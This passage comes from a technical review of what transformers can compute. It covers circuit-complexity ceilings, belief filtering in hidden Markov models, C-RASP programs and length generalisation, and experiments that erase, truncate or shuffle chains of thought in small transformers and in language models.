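He and colleagues proved that a constant-depth circuit could not have written such a chain from the input alone. They measure the distance between two ways of writing chains by the largest difference in the probability of any set of chains, averaged over inputs. A model's accuracy can exceed the ceiling by at most the distance between its chains and those of a constant-depth circuit. If a model is always right on long A5 sequences, its chains must therefore be at a distance of at least about 59/60 from the circuit's, where 1 would mean no overlap.

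### Exact Bayesian filtering outside the class

The A5 source is a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits tokens. If the source stops after each element with a fixed probability and then emits the product, it needs only 61 hidden states, one for each possible running product and one for the end. An ideal predictor keeps a belief state, which *On Limitation of Transformer for Learning HMMs* (2024) defines as the probability of each hidden state given all the tokens so far. Updating this belief by Bayes's rule after each token is called filtering.

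For the A5 source, the tokens determine the hidden state, so exact filtering means computing the running product. Unless TC0 equals NC1, no log-precision transformer can do this at every length in a single forward pass. If the stopping probability is fixed, however, long sequences are very rare, so the failure may barely affect the average over all lengths. The bound of 5.91 bits applies when we test long sequences separately.

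*A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats such cases as a general problem. It starts with a distribution that may be too complex for bounded-depth circuits to model and looks for a "lifted" version over a larger space that these circuits can model. Hidden Markov models are its main example, because the hidden states follow simple step-by-step rules even when the visible tokens depend on the distant past. Writing out the running products lifts the A5 source in this sense.

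Many hidden Markov models are much easier, because noise makes old information less relevant. *Transformers as Multi-task Learners* (2025) proves that, under an assumption of this kind, a belief based only on the most recent tokens approximates the exact one. If the influence of old tokens shrinks by a constant factor at each step, the number of tokens needed for an error of 1/n is proportional to log n. A table over that many tokens has polynomially many rows, so a constant-depth circuit can store it. In the A5 source, old tokens never lose their influence, since changing the first element always changes the product.

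Trained networks can do well on the easier kind of source. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025), a transformer with 2.68 million parameters closely matched the exact filter's uncertainty, including on sequences 2.5 times as long as its training sequences. Changing how a source's updates combine can move exact filtering out of TC0, although renaming its hidden states doesn't change its difficulty.

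The number of hidden states is therefore a poor measure of what a transformer can predict. *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (Young and Witbrock, 2024) starts from an ideal predictor that weighs every computable hypothesis, and suggests that transformers might instead resemble mixtures of simpler machines, such as finite automata. But an automaton with 60 states solves the A5 word problem, so an ideal mixture of all finite automata would learn to predict the last token of the A5 source. A transformer cannot do so in one forward pass for long sequences unless TC0 equals NC1.

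### Constrained belief updates

Theorists can also start from the exact form of attention instead of a circuit class. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) does this for a family of hidden Markov models called Mess3. A Mess3 source has three hidden states, each with its own token (0, 1 or 2). At each step, it moves to each of the other two states with probability x and otherwise stays where it is. It then emits its new state's token with probability α and each of the other two tokens with probability (1 − α)/2.

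Exact filtering is recursive, since each update starts from the belief that the previous one produced. A single attention layer can't work this way. It computes a vector for each earlier token separately and adds these vectors with non-negative weights. Piotrowski and colleagues therefore replaced the exact belief with a sum of independent corrections. If π is the belief before any tokens, the constrained belief at position d is

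r_d = π + Σ_s [ P(state at d | token at s) − π ]

In Mess3, π gives each state a probability of 1/3. Seeing the token 0 on its own changes the probability of the corresponding state from 1/3 to α. After the source takes n more steps, only a fraction (1 − 3x)^n of this change remains. The theory therefore predicts that attention to a token n places back is proportional to (1 − 3x)^n, whatever the token is. It also predicts that the vectors attention adds have directions that depend only on the token, and that they point towards the corners of a triangle in which each corner represents certainty about one state.

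For example, let x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, so that each correction shrinks by a factor of 0.55 per step. After two 0s in a row, the constrained belief in the matching state is 0.75 and the exact belief is 0.73. After a long run of 0s, the constrained belief approaches 0.93 and the exact belief approaches 0.82. The sum overstates repeated evidence because it computes each token's correction as if that token were the only one observed.

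To test the theory, Piotrowski and colleagues trained a separate one-layer transformer on next-token prediction for each pair of x and α values. They ran every sequence of up to ten tokens through the networks and plotted the internal vectors along the directions in which they varied most. Each sequence gives one point, and the points form a fractal. After the attention step, the fractal closely matched the one the constrained equation predicts. After the feedforward part, it matched the fractal of exact beliefs. So the feedforward part had learned a nonlinear correction that turned the constrained beliefs into nearly exact ones.

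The attention weights and added vectors also agreed with the predictions. The fit was close for α between 0.2 and 0.6 and gradually worsened outside this range. At the first two positions, the vectors that represent the input tokens pointed opposite to the predicted direction, which Piotrowski and colleagues could not explain.

They adapted the Bayesian equations to the operations attention can perform, assumed that the first layer computes the result, and derived the weights from that assumption. They did not prove that this solution minimises the loss, so their equation is not yet a constrained optimum in the strict sense. They also leave open why gradient descent finds this solution.

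The theory also predicts when one attention head is not enough. If x is greater than 1/3, then 1 − 3x is negative, so the corrections alternate in sign. At x = 0.5, the source never stays in the same state, so evidence for a state now is evidence against it at the next step. Attention weights can't be negative, so one head can't produce this pattern. As predicted, networks with one head were less accurate and formed an incomplete version of the fractal. In networks with two heads, one head handled tokens at even distances and the other handled tokens at odd distances, with vectors pointing in opposite directions. Their fractal closely matched the exact one.

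From the form of attention, we can predict how the network represents its beliefs and, in this case, which of two networks will have the higher loss. We can't predict either from a circuit class, which only gives a lower bound on the excess loss. In Mess3 that bound is close to zero, because old tokens lose their influence and so even AC0 contains almost exact predictors. The class also doesn't distinguish a network with one head from a network with two, because both lie in TC0.

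## Finer classes that predict length generalisation

Knowing that a task is in TC0 isn't enough to predict how a trained transformer will behave on inputs longer than those it was trained on. TC0 contains sorting, parity and addition. Transformers trained to sort short lists can often sort longer ones, but those trained on short parity or addition problems usually fail on longer ones. AC0 is no better a predictor, because it contains addition and excludes majority, at which transformers succeed. Theorists have therefore looked for smaller classes, defined by programs instead of circuits.

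### Programs for attention

In 2021, Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav designed RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Some operations change each element of a sequence separately, as the feedforward part does. Others choose, for each position, the positions that meet some condition and average the values there, as attention does. RASP has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

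RASP includes programs that a transformer can express but would rarely learn. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, therefore restricted it to RASP-L, for "learnable". Its numbers are small integers. A program can compare two positions or step to the next or previous one, but it can't do other arithmetic on positions, so it can't, for example, look up the middle of the prompt. They exclude such arithmetic because position codes learned for it on 20 tokens will probably not work on 50.

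"What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn? A Study in Length Generalization" conjectures that a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs if a single transformer can do the task at every length, a simple RASP-L program solves the task, and the training data rule out any shorter program that fails on longer inputs. The paper suggests this may happen because training tends to find the shortest RASP-L program that fits the data.

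Results on four tasks with short programs supported the conjecture. Networks trained to count from one number to another on sequences of up to 60 tokens were almost perfect at 150. Networks that copied strings without repeated tokens generalised from 40 tokens to 50, and networks that sorted lists did well at 50 after training on 35. The fourth task was finding the most common symbol, and even networks trained on at most 10 symbols had a median accuracy of 50 per cent at length 60. Zhou and colleagues found no simple program for parity, addition or copying with repeats, and networks failed to generalise on these tasks. On parity and addition, the networks did no better than chance on inputs only five tokens longer than the training data.

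The conjecture also suggested how to change a task so that networks would generalise. When two numbers are added, each carry depends on the digits to its right, so writing the answer from right to left gives a shorter program. With this change and a letter beside each digit to mark its place, most networks trained on more than 40 digits could add 50-digit numbers, even when the carry ran through every digit. Writing down the running parity made parity learnable in the same way. For the task of finding the most common symbol, a scratchpad that looks natural to people but needs a longer program made performance worse.

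### A language built on counting

Nobody has fully formalised RASP-L, so it is hard to prove that a task has no RASP-L program. C-RASP, which Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced in 2024, makes such proofs possible. Every value in a C-RASP program is either a truth value or a count. The program can check which symbol is at a position, count how many positions, up to and including the current one, satisfy a condition, add and subtract counts, and compare them. It can also combine truth values with "and" and "not".

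The following program checks whether a string of brackets is properly balanced:

1. open(i) = the number of "(" up to position i
2. close(i) = the number of ")" up to position i
3. bad(i) = true if open(i) < close(i)
4. errors(i) = the number of positions j up to i where bad(j) is true
5. Accept if, at the last position, errors = 0 and open = close.

For the string `())(`, `open` and `close` are both 2 at the end, but at position 3 there are two closing brackets and only one opening bracket. The program therefore counts one error and rejects the string.

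A transformer can run this program at any length. A head that attends equally to all positions computes each count divided by the number of positions, and the feedforward part can compare two such fractions because they have the same denominator. Line 4 counts the results of an earlier comparison, so it needs a second layer. A program's depth is the number of counts nested inside each other, which is two here. A short program also needs only a narrow network. According to *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026), it is enough for the vectors to have about twice as many entries as the program has variables.

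### Why parity has no program

C-RASP can't compute parity, and strings that contain only 1s show why. In such a string, the simplest counts at position i are either i or 0. A comparison between these counts, such as 2i > i + 7, can change its truth value only once as i grows, in this case at i = 8. Once all the first-level comparisons have stopped changing, a count of the positions where one of them holds either grows by one at each step or stays the same. Comparisons between these new counts therefore stop changing too, and the same argument applies to each later level of the program. Beyond some length, the program gives the same answer for every string of 1s, while the correct answer alternates as the length increases.

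One extended version of C-RASP can also use two kinds of positional information. Local functions give a position access to neighbours within a fixed distance, and periodic functions give, for example, whether a position is odd or even. Neither helps if we surround every 1 with the same number of 0s, making the padding longer than any distance the program uses and the length of each block a multiple of every period it uses. Every 1 then has the same surroundings and the same place in each cycle. The program has to tell an odd number of identical blocks from an even number, and it can't, by the first argument.

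This also explains how C-RASP avoids Hahn and Rofin's objection that any class containing majority and position comparisons seems to contain parity. Their formula compares, at each position, the number of 1s so far with the total number in the string. A C-RASP program can't compute that total at most positions, because its counts exclude everything after the current position. If counts could also include later positions, a program could recognise parity.

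C-RASP also excludes a task that looks much easier, which is to decide whether the last symbol other than e in a string of a's, b's and e's is b. This is like reading a variable after a series of assignments, where e means "no change". A recurrent network needs to remember only the last value. The task would count as easy by average sensitivity, since only the last few symbols matter in a random string.

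### The idealised learner

In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Xinting Huang, Andy Yang and colleagues turned the conjecture into a theorem about an idealised learner. For each context length n, the learner sees the correct output f for every input of length up to n/2. It considers only transformers that reproduce all these outputs exactly, and chooses one, T_n, whose penalty R is within 1/n of the lowest possible:

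R(T_n) ≤ 1/n + inf { R(T) : T matches f on all inputs of length up to n/2 }

The penalty adds up the numbers of layers and heads, the bits of precision, the size of the weights and the rank of the matrices that carry information between positions. It also penalises attention that depends only on where two tokens are, which discourages a network from linking distant positions that never occurred together in training. The penalty doesn't depend on the size of the vectors.

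The theorem applies to every function with a C-RASP program that uses at most local and periodic positional information. For each such function, it guarantees a length N₀ such that, for every n greater than N₀, the learner's transformer is correct on all inputs up to length n after training only on inputs up to length n/2.

The proof works by elimination. Suppose one algorithm computes f at every length with a penalty of at most 40. The learner then never chooses a transformer with a penalty above 41. Xinting Huang and colleagues show that the transformers it chooses implement only finitely many algorithms between them. Each wrong algorithm fails at some length, so once the training inputs are long enough, only correct algorithms remain.

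Failure to generalise is harder to prove than success. For copying strings with repeated symbols, the proof uses the log N bottleneck between the two halves of a prompt. This bottleneck holds at any fixed penalty and is far too narrow for copying N symbols. Adding zero to a number or multiplying it by one copies it, so the same limit applies to addition and multiplication. For these tasks the penalty has to grow with the input length. The learner must then fail infinitely often if the test inputs are long enough compared with the training inputs, although it might still handle inputs twice as long as those in training. The bottleneck doesn't prove failure on parity, because one bit is enough to summarise the first half. Huang and colleagues left open whether the learner fails on every function without a C-RASP program.

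Real training differs from this procedure because networks see only a sample of the possible inputs, gradient descent may not find the lowest penalty, and the penalty is not part of standard training. Huang and colleagues argue that random initialisation keeps the last term small in wide networks, so ordinary training may have a similar preference. The learner also has to use the same algorithm wherever a problem appears in the context, and the theorem gives no value for N₀.

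### Tests on eight tasks and seventeen languages

Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 51 to 100 and 101 to 150 tokens. They predicted that networks with learned position codes would generalise if a C-RASP program with local and periodic functions could solve the task, and that networks without position codes would generalise only if a program without these functions could solve it.

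| Task | Program without positions | Program with positions | In AC0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of two symbols | yes | yes | no |
| Most common of 26 symbols | yes | yes | no |
| Sorting | yes | yes | yes |
| Three interleaved majorities | none found | yes | no |
| Copying without repeats | no | yes | yes |
| Copying with repeats | no | no | yes |
| Addition | no | no | yes |
| Parity | no | no | no |

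The results at 101 to 150 tokens matched the two program columns, but membership in AC0 didn't predict success. For example, copying without repeats generalised with position codes but not without them.

They also used 17 regular languages that Satwik Bhattamishra and colleagues collected in 2020. They found programs for 13 and proved that the other four have none. Transformers generalised on the 13 and failed on the four, which include the "last symbol other than e" task. Dot-depth, a standard measure of complexity for some of these languages, was a worse predictor. For example, transformers succeeded on a language of dot-depth 12 and failed on one of dot-depth 2.

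Networks that were all perfect on the training lengths sometimes behaved differently on longer inputs. So for most tasks, Huang and colleagues picked the settings that did best on lengths 51 to 100 among those with perfect accuracy up to 50. The successes therefore show that some settings generalise, not that most do. The failures are more convincing, because they occurred even when the settings were chosen for doing well on longer inputs.

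### Predicting the number of layers

C-RASP can also predict how deep a network has to be. In *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025) proved that C-RASP programs of depth k recognise the same languages as k-layer transformers that have no positional encodings and round every number to a fixed precision except inside the attention sums.

They then studied the languages L_k, which contain the strings with k alternating blocks of a's and b's, starting with a. For example, aabbba is in L₃. They proved that k layers are enough to recognise L_k and that k − 1 are not.

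Their proof represents a string as a path on a grid that goes right for each a and up for each b. A first-level comparison between counts, such as twice the a's against three times the b's, divides the grid along a straight line. Since a program has finitely many comparisons, there is always a large rectangle that no line crosses. Inside it the results of the comparisons never change, so the program loses one level of depth. Reaching the next rectangle takes one more block of the string. When only one level is left, the program can use the total numbers of a's and b's in the rectangle but not their order, so it can't distinguish a run of b's followed by a's from a run of a's followed by b's, even though the two produce different numbers of blocks.

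Yang and colleagues gave the networks only strings from L_k and trained them to predict at each position whether the string could end there. This is easier than recognising L_k and takes k − 2 layers. For each language, they trained networks with 1 to 10 layers on 800 strings of 201 to 250 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 400. They counted a string as correct only if the network was right at every position.

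| Language | Predicted layers | Accuracy with that many | Accuracy with one fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₄ | 2 | 100% | 22% |
| L₅ | 3 | 100% | 51% |
| L₆ | 4 | 100% | 37% |
| L₇ | 5 | 100% | 49% |
| L₈ | 6 | 95% | 75% |
| L₉ | 7 | 95% | 66% |
| L₁₀ | 8 | 96% | 77% |
| L₁₁ | 9 | 96% | 31% |
| L₁₂ | 10 | 62% | 27% |

The theory gives the exact number of layers without fitting any constants to trained networks, unlike the logarithmic relation between depth and length for the A5 word problem. The prediction depends on the network having no position codes, because a network that can look at the previous symbol could count the places where the symbol changes, which takes two layers for any L_k. Yang and colleagues used other languages to prove a similar hierarchy for networks with common position codes, but they expect its limits to appear only on extremely long inputs.

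Exempting attention sums from rounding also matters. Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder–Decoder Transformers*, studied the older design, where one network reads the input and another writes the output, without position codes and with rounding at every step. Such a transformer can check whether a string has exactly five a's but not whether it has more a's than b's, because rounded sums stop growing. The transformers in the length experiments learned majority easily, so the model that exempts attention sums from rounding describes them better at those lengths.

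### What the constraint set and the preference contribute

The idealised learner gives an optimality explanation with two parts, a constraint set and a preference among its members. The preference applies only after the learner has fitted the training data perfectly, so greater simplicity cannot make up for an error, as it could under a penalty with a fixed weight.

As with parity, the preference has to determine what happens on longer inputs, because the constraint set alone doesn't. C-RASP programs describe functions whose penalty stays below some fixed limit, however long the inputs get. C-RASP is not the constraint set in this account, because the learner's vectors can be as large as necessary, so it can reproduce any function up to length n/2.

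The architecture still matters because it determines the resources each function needs. With position codes, copying strings without repeated symbols needs few enough resources to generalise. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) changes these requirements by letting a network repeat its layers more often on longer problems, which improved length generalisation on parity, addition and copying. In the experiments with L_k, depth is a hard constraint, so a network with too few layers must fail at some length regardless of the preference. The preference is needed only to explain the successes.

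There is less evidence that real training favours short programs. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a large, randomly initialised transformer mixes many computations together, so a short program may still be hard to learn. The training data also have to rule out simpler alternatives. Zhou and colleagues found no generalisation on the counting task when all training sequences had the same length.

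### Whether the classes were fitted to known failures

RASP-L can be criticised as circular, because Zhou and colleagues restricted RASP to what they thought transformers could learn, and others had already reported that transformers struggle with parity and addition. The failures on these tasks are therefore weak evidence for the conjecture. Zhou and colleagues' changes to the tasks are better evidence, especially the scratchpad that made performance worse, although earlier work had already shown that addition is easier from right to left.

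C-RASP has a more independent origin. Yang and Chiang designed it to describe what transformers can express, and proved that its power lies between that of fixed-precision and arbitrary-precision transformers. Whether a task has a C-RASP program is a mathematical fact, so nobody can adjust it after an experiment. Huang and colleagues added local and periodic functions, which follow from their penalty and the limited precision, but they chose the penalty themselves. They also took most of their tasks from earlier studies of length generalisation.

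The L_k experiments tested a new prediction on languages chosen for that purpose. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) also tests C-RASP on regular languages, training transformers on strings of up to 200 symbols and testing them on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed high for languages in C-RASP and fell steadily with length for the others.

Other researchers have extended the guarantee to more tasks. Plain C-RASP assumes a fixed alphabet, which is awkward for tasks such as sorting a list of distinct numbers, where longer inputs need more symbols. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) uses an extension called C\*-RASP that can match symbols with each other. According to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers* (2026), this lets the idealised learner train on a growing vocabulary as well as growing lengths.

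### How long the training inputs must be

The theory would be more useful if we knew N₀, the length after which the learner is guaranteed to generalise. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) reports that no algorithm can compute such a bound for C-RASP as a whole. A restricted fragment with finite precision has a bound, but it is exponential, and this can't be improved. Such bounds are hard to reconcile with experiments in which networks generalised after training on 50 tokens. Part of the explanation may be that the longest necessary examples are very repetitive. A thousand a's in a row can be written briefly as a^1000, and the bound becomes polynomial if we measure examples by the length of such descriptions.

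Without a usable value for N₀, a single failure can't easily refute the theory. If a network trained on 50-token inputs failed on a task with a C-RASP program, someone could always reply that the training inputs were too short.

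## Trained models measured against the ceiling

The ceiling of a task is the best accuracy that circuits of fixed depth and fixed polynomial size can reach on long inputs. He et al. compared this ceiling with the accuracy of large language models and of small transformers they trained themselves. Most of their results match the predictions. But several of the failures also appear on tasks whose ceiling is 1, so a match doesn't show that the ceiling caused the failure.

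### Three theorems about chains

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought and then answers in one more forward pass. An experimenter can edit the chain before that last pass. He and colleagues proved three theorems about this procedure, and all three hold whatever training the model has had:

1. If the experimenter replaces the chain with text that doesn't depend on it, such as filler tokens or a copy of the question, the accuracy can't exceed the ceiling. The passes that wrote the original chain no longer affect the answer, so only a constant-depth computation remains.
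2. A constant-depth circuit can't closely imitate the chains of a model that beats the ceiling, because the model's accuracy exceeds the ceiling by at most the distance between its chains and the circuit's.
3. After any edit, some constant-depth circuit can read the answer from the question and the edited chain at least as accurately as the model does. The model's last pass is itself such a circuit, so it can't add any long serial computation after the chain ends.

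The theorem on erasing gives only a ceiling on accuracy after the chain is erased. If that ceiling is 1, any accuracy is consistent with the theorem.

The theorem on reading is also one-sided. High accuracy after an edit means that the edited chain still contains the answer in an easily readable form, but low accuracy may result from how the transformer reads the chain. To prove this, He and colleagues constructed two transformers that write identical chains, consisting of the running products followed by many copies of the answer. One transformer answers with the most common token in the chain, so shuffling the tokens doesn't change its answer. The other first checks that the chain is in the right order, and gives a fixed answer if it isn't. When they built both by hand and shuffled the chains, the first transformer's accuracy stayed at 1.000 and the second's fell to between 0.015 and 0.018.

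### Small transformers with and without a chain

For the main experiments, He and colleagues trained transformers with two, four or eight layers on the word problems of four groups. A5, the cyclic group Z60 and the solvable group A4 × Z5 all have 60 elements, so their word problems have the same vocabulary size and the same chance of a correct random guess. The fourth group, S5, has 120 elements.

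On A5, networks that wrote out the running products had an accuracy of 1.000 at every length up to 128. When He and colleagues replaced those products with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 0.0148 and 0.0188. Guessing gives 1/60, or 0.0167, and a test on 10,000 sequences has a standard error of about 0.0013, so these networks did no better than guessing.

Reinforcement learning didn't change this. He and colleagues took four-layer networks that had partly learned to write the chain for 32 elements and rewarded them only for correct final answers. Across three algorithms, the networks' accuracy was 0.709 to 0.804 with the chain and 0.014 to 0.019 when it was erased.

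He and colleagues also trained networks without a chain of thought, and helped them as much as possible by supplying the correct running product as the training target at every position. The table gives approximate accuracies for four-layer networks on sequences of 128 elements.

| Group | Ceiling | With its chain | Chain erased | Trained without a chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z60 | 1 | 1 | 1/60 | 1 |
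| A4 × Z5 | 1 | 1 | 1/60 | 1/4 |
| S5 | 1/60 | 1 | 1/120 | 1/60 |
| A5 | 1/60 | 1 | 1/60 | 1/60 |

Erasing the chain reduces accuracy to chance on every group, including Z60, which the same architecture can solve without a chain. Once a network has learned to copy its last running product, training doesn't push it to learn another method. Erasing the chain therefore shows that the network relies on it, but not that the task requires one. On parity, networks trained with a chain likewise fell from an accuracy of 1.000 to about 0.5 when it was erased, although 15 of 18 networks trained without one reached at least 0.997.

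The networks that never had a chain of thought provide a better test. They solved Z60 and failed on A5, as expected from the ceilings, but they also failed on most of A4 × Z5, which the ceilings don't rule out. One round of counting is enough to determine which of 15 four-member classes the product belongs to. The networks found the class almost perfectly but did no better than chance within it, choosing the right member a quarter of the time.

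He and colleagues conclude that training didn't find the constant-depth circuit for the rest of the product. Four layers may also be too few, since the construction that covers all solvable groups needs 32 layers for this group. In either case, TC0 doesn't separate what these networks can do from what they can't. A simpler rule is that a network computes whatever one round of counting can reveal and guesses the rest. This rule predicts all four values in the last column, while the ceilings predict only three. Under it, the A5 networks would score 1/60 even if TC0 equalled NC1, so their failure doesn't specifically support the class limit.

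The training targets also mattered. On S5, counting the odd permutations doubles the chance of a right guess, and most networks trained with running targets learned to do so at lengths from 16 to 128. Networks trained only on the final answer didn't learn this at lengths 16 to 64, even after 120,000 steps. They learned almost nothing about any of the four groups, not even Z60 with sequences of eight elements. Their results on A5 would have closely matched the ceiling, though for a reason unrelated to it.

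### The length at which accuracy collapses

Without a chain, the small networks could still solve short A5 sequences. He and colleagues measured the tracked prefix, the longest initial part of a sequence over which a network gives every running product with at least 90 per cent accuracy.

| Layers | Tracked prefix | Accuracy on the whole sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 8 elements | collapses at length 16 |
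| 4 | about 30 elements | collapses at length 64 |
| 8 | about 110 elements | still 0.886 at length 64 |

The theory implies that such a limit exists for any fixed number of layers if TC0 differs from NC1, but it doesn't predict where it is. The best upper estimate of the layers needed is much too high. It comes from a construction for regular languages that needs 33 layers for 110 elements, while a trained network succeeded with eight.

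Fitting the length to trained networks doesn't give a stable constant either. Merrill and Sabharwal fitted a formula to networks of the same width on the same group, and it gives about 31 elements for eight layers instead of 110. They required 95 per cent accuracy instead of 90 and trained on sequences of up to 1,024 elements, so the collapse length seems to depend on training and testing methods as well as on the architecture.

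The evidence for a fixed limit is also weaker for deep networks than for shallow ones. With two and four layers, the tracked prefix stayed the same as sequences got longer. The eight-layer networks reached 110 elements out of at most 128, which leaves little room to see whether they had levelled off. At length 256, even the Z60 networks lost accuracy because they had not trained long enough, so He and colleagues left those results out of the comparison.

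Comparing depths doesn't isolate the class limit, because transformers in earlier experiments also needed more layers for longer sequences on A4 × Z5. Results on A5 would differ from those on the solvable groups only if deep enough networks solved A4 × Z5 at every length and still failed on A5. No experiment has yet found this difference.

To test shorter chains, He and colleagues trained four-layer networks to write only every k-th running product, so each step had to combine k elements. Only the full chain worked; with any shorter one, accuracy was no better than guessing. They take this as evidence that a chain has to grow with the input, but a chain with half as many steps grows with the input too. The failure of slightly shortened chains is almost certainly a failure of training. With half as many steps, each step needs only the product of three elements, which a table with 216,000 rows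 can supply, and four-layer networks with running targets could track 30 elements in a single pass. He and colleagues conjecture only that the chain length must grow at least in proportion to n/log n, which is less than n.

### Language models on the same groups

He and colleagues also gave the word problems to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Each element of the group became a named orientation of an object, and the prompt listed the effect of every rotation the model needed. The model had to name the final orientation, which was again one of 60 possibilities. The table gives the results for the largest model, which could write up to 2,048 tokens.

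| Rotations | A5 | Z60 | A4 × Z5 | A5, chain replaced by filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| 16 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Without a usable chain, no model scored above 0.030 on A5 at any length. This is consistent with the ceiling of 1/60, but the models did just as badly on Z60 and A4 × Z5, where the ceiling is 1. He et al. had expected filler to do almost no harm on these two solvable groups, and report that they were wrong. The models seem to apply one rotation after another on all three groups, without using the shortcut that counting provides.

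The failure at four rotations is especially hard to attribute to a circuit-class limit, because that limit concerns long sequences and four rotations require only four lookups in tables in the prompt. In Greenblatt's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 answered more than three quarters of four-hop questions from tables in the prompt without writing any reasoning. A transformer can therefore do a similar number of lookups in one pass, and the Qwen3 models had either not learned to do this at all or not learned to do it with this kind of prompt.

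The decline with longer sequences is no better evidence. He et al. link the fall in accuracy from 0.62 at 4 rotations to 0.075 at 12 to their theorem on imitating chains, because the chain had a fixed maximum length. But accuracy declined in the same way on Z60, and the 2,048-token limit allows about 170 tokens per rotation even at 12 rotations, far more than the theory requires.

Accuracy can drop sharply even when the ceiling is 1. In one task, models had to count marked items in a text. At a length setting of 16, Qwen3-32B had an accuracy of 0.97 with its chain of thought and 0.17 with filler, even though constant-depth circuits with majority gates can count.

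### Edited chains on competition mathematics

Nobody knows the ceiling for ordinary benchmarks. He et al. tested three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models and Qwen3-32B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. They also tested Qwen3-32B on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American contest whose answers are whole numbers below 1,000. After editing the chain of thought, they forced the model to state its answer immediately.

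Replacing the chain with filler reduced accuracy by 0.52 to 0.60 on MATH-500, and by 0.82 and 0.69 on the two AIME sets. The models still scored 0.13 to 0.33 on MATH-500, with the largest model scoring highest. The theorem on erasing implies that this remaining accuracy can't exceed the ceiling. It is only a lower bound on the ceiling, because a better network might solve many more of the problems in a single pass. The drop in accuracy measures how much these models rely on their chains.

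When Qwen3-32B was given the first 25 per cent of its reasoning chain, it answered 13 per cent of the 2024 AIME problems correctly, and that part of the chain already stated the right answer in 16 per cent of cases. With 50 per cent of the chain, the figures were 33 and 38 per cent, and with 75 per cent they were 60 and 68 per cent. The model therefore seems to have mostly copied an answer when it could find one.

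Cutting a chain of thought short can reduce accuracy more than removing it. *Broken Chains* (Su, Purushothaman and colleagues, 2026) limited four language models to a share of the tokens they normally used. At half its usual tokens, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 17 per cent of problems with a truncated chain but 53 per cent when it had to answer directly. Grok 4.1 still solved 83 per cent with only a tenth of its usual tokens. A larger token allowance can't lower the best achievable accuracy, so the loss for DeepSeek-V3.2 must come from how the model responds to an unfinished chain. Its training had probably not prepared it for one.

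In tests by He and colleagues, shuffling the sentences of a chain changed accuracy by at most 0.045, while shuffling its tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing everything. At least a third of the token-shuffled chains still contained the answer. He and colleagues argue that finding the answer would require putting the tokens back in order, which they call serial work that a single pass can't do. Their theorems don't imply this explanation, and their two hand-built transformers show that shuffling can lower accuracy for quite different reasons.

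Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, provide a control that counts against this explanation. They shuffled chains from three models at several levels and forced an immediate answer. On the 2025 AIME, the accuracies were as follows:

| Edit | OLMo-3.1-32B | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 91% | 89% |
| Shuffled lines | 78% | 91% | 90% |
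| Shuffled words | 78% | 62% | 90% |
| Shuffled tokens | 1% | 3% | 16% |

Shuffling the words destroys their order as thoroughly as shuffling the tokens, but it leaves each word and number intact. Two of the three models lost no accuracy. The models mainly depend on whole words and numbers, since a single pass can apparently find an answer in a disordered list of them. When Chen and colleagues instead masked every digit in the chains, accuracy fell to zero.

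### Whether a benchmark has a complexity class

Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, assigned five well-known benchmarks to complexity classes and used each class to predict how much a chain of thought would help. The study compared short direct answers with written reasoning for three models of 7 to 32 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | Content | Assigned class | Gain from a chain, in percentage points |
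|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | grade-school word problems | P-complete (the hardest problems in P) | 54 to 68 |
| MATH | competition problems | P-complete | 55 to 68 |
| MMLU | multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | TC0 | 2 to 5 |
| ARC-Challenge | school science questions | TC0 | 0 to 3 |
| HumanEval | short Python functions | L (logarithmic memory) | −29 to 23 |

The gains fit the classes fairly well, but a finite benchmark has no meaningful complexity class. A lookup table with 800 rows can answer 800 questions, so every benchmark is trivially in AC0. To assign a class, we have to treat the questions as samples from an infinite family, and the same questions belong to many families. GSM8K problems take between two and eight steps of arithmetic. If we extend them to larger numbers but keep at most eight steps, a TC0 circuit can do the calculations, because each operation has constant depth.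 The family might be harder only if the number of steps can also grow without limit, and the GSM8K problems don't determine which extension to choose.

People and models also disagree about the labels. Kurtulush asked another language model to classify individual questions by the kind of computation they need, and its agreement with the original labels was only 0.293, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. For ARC, it matched the original labels on 1.5 per cent of the questions. Kurtulush therefore treats the specific labels as rough guides and relies only on the broader depth classes.

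The unconditional bound on function composition motivates the study, but Kurtulush calculates that for these models the bound would apply only to prompts so long that their token count has more than 10³⁴ digits.

The results within each benchmark don't depend on a class. Kurtulush sorted the GSM8K problems by number of calculation steps. The 32-billion-parameter model's direct answers were right on 54 per cent of one-step problems, 18 per cent of those with four to six steps, and 7 per cent of those with seven or more. With a chain of thought, the figures stayed between 91 and 98 per cent. The advantage of the chain was about as large when Kurtulush changed the names and numbers in the problems, so the models weren't just recalling memorised answers.

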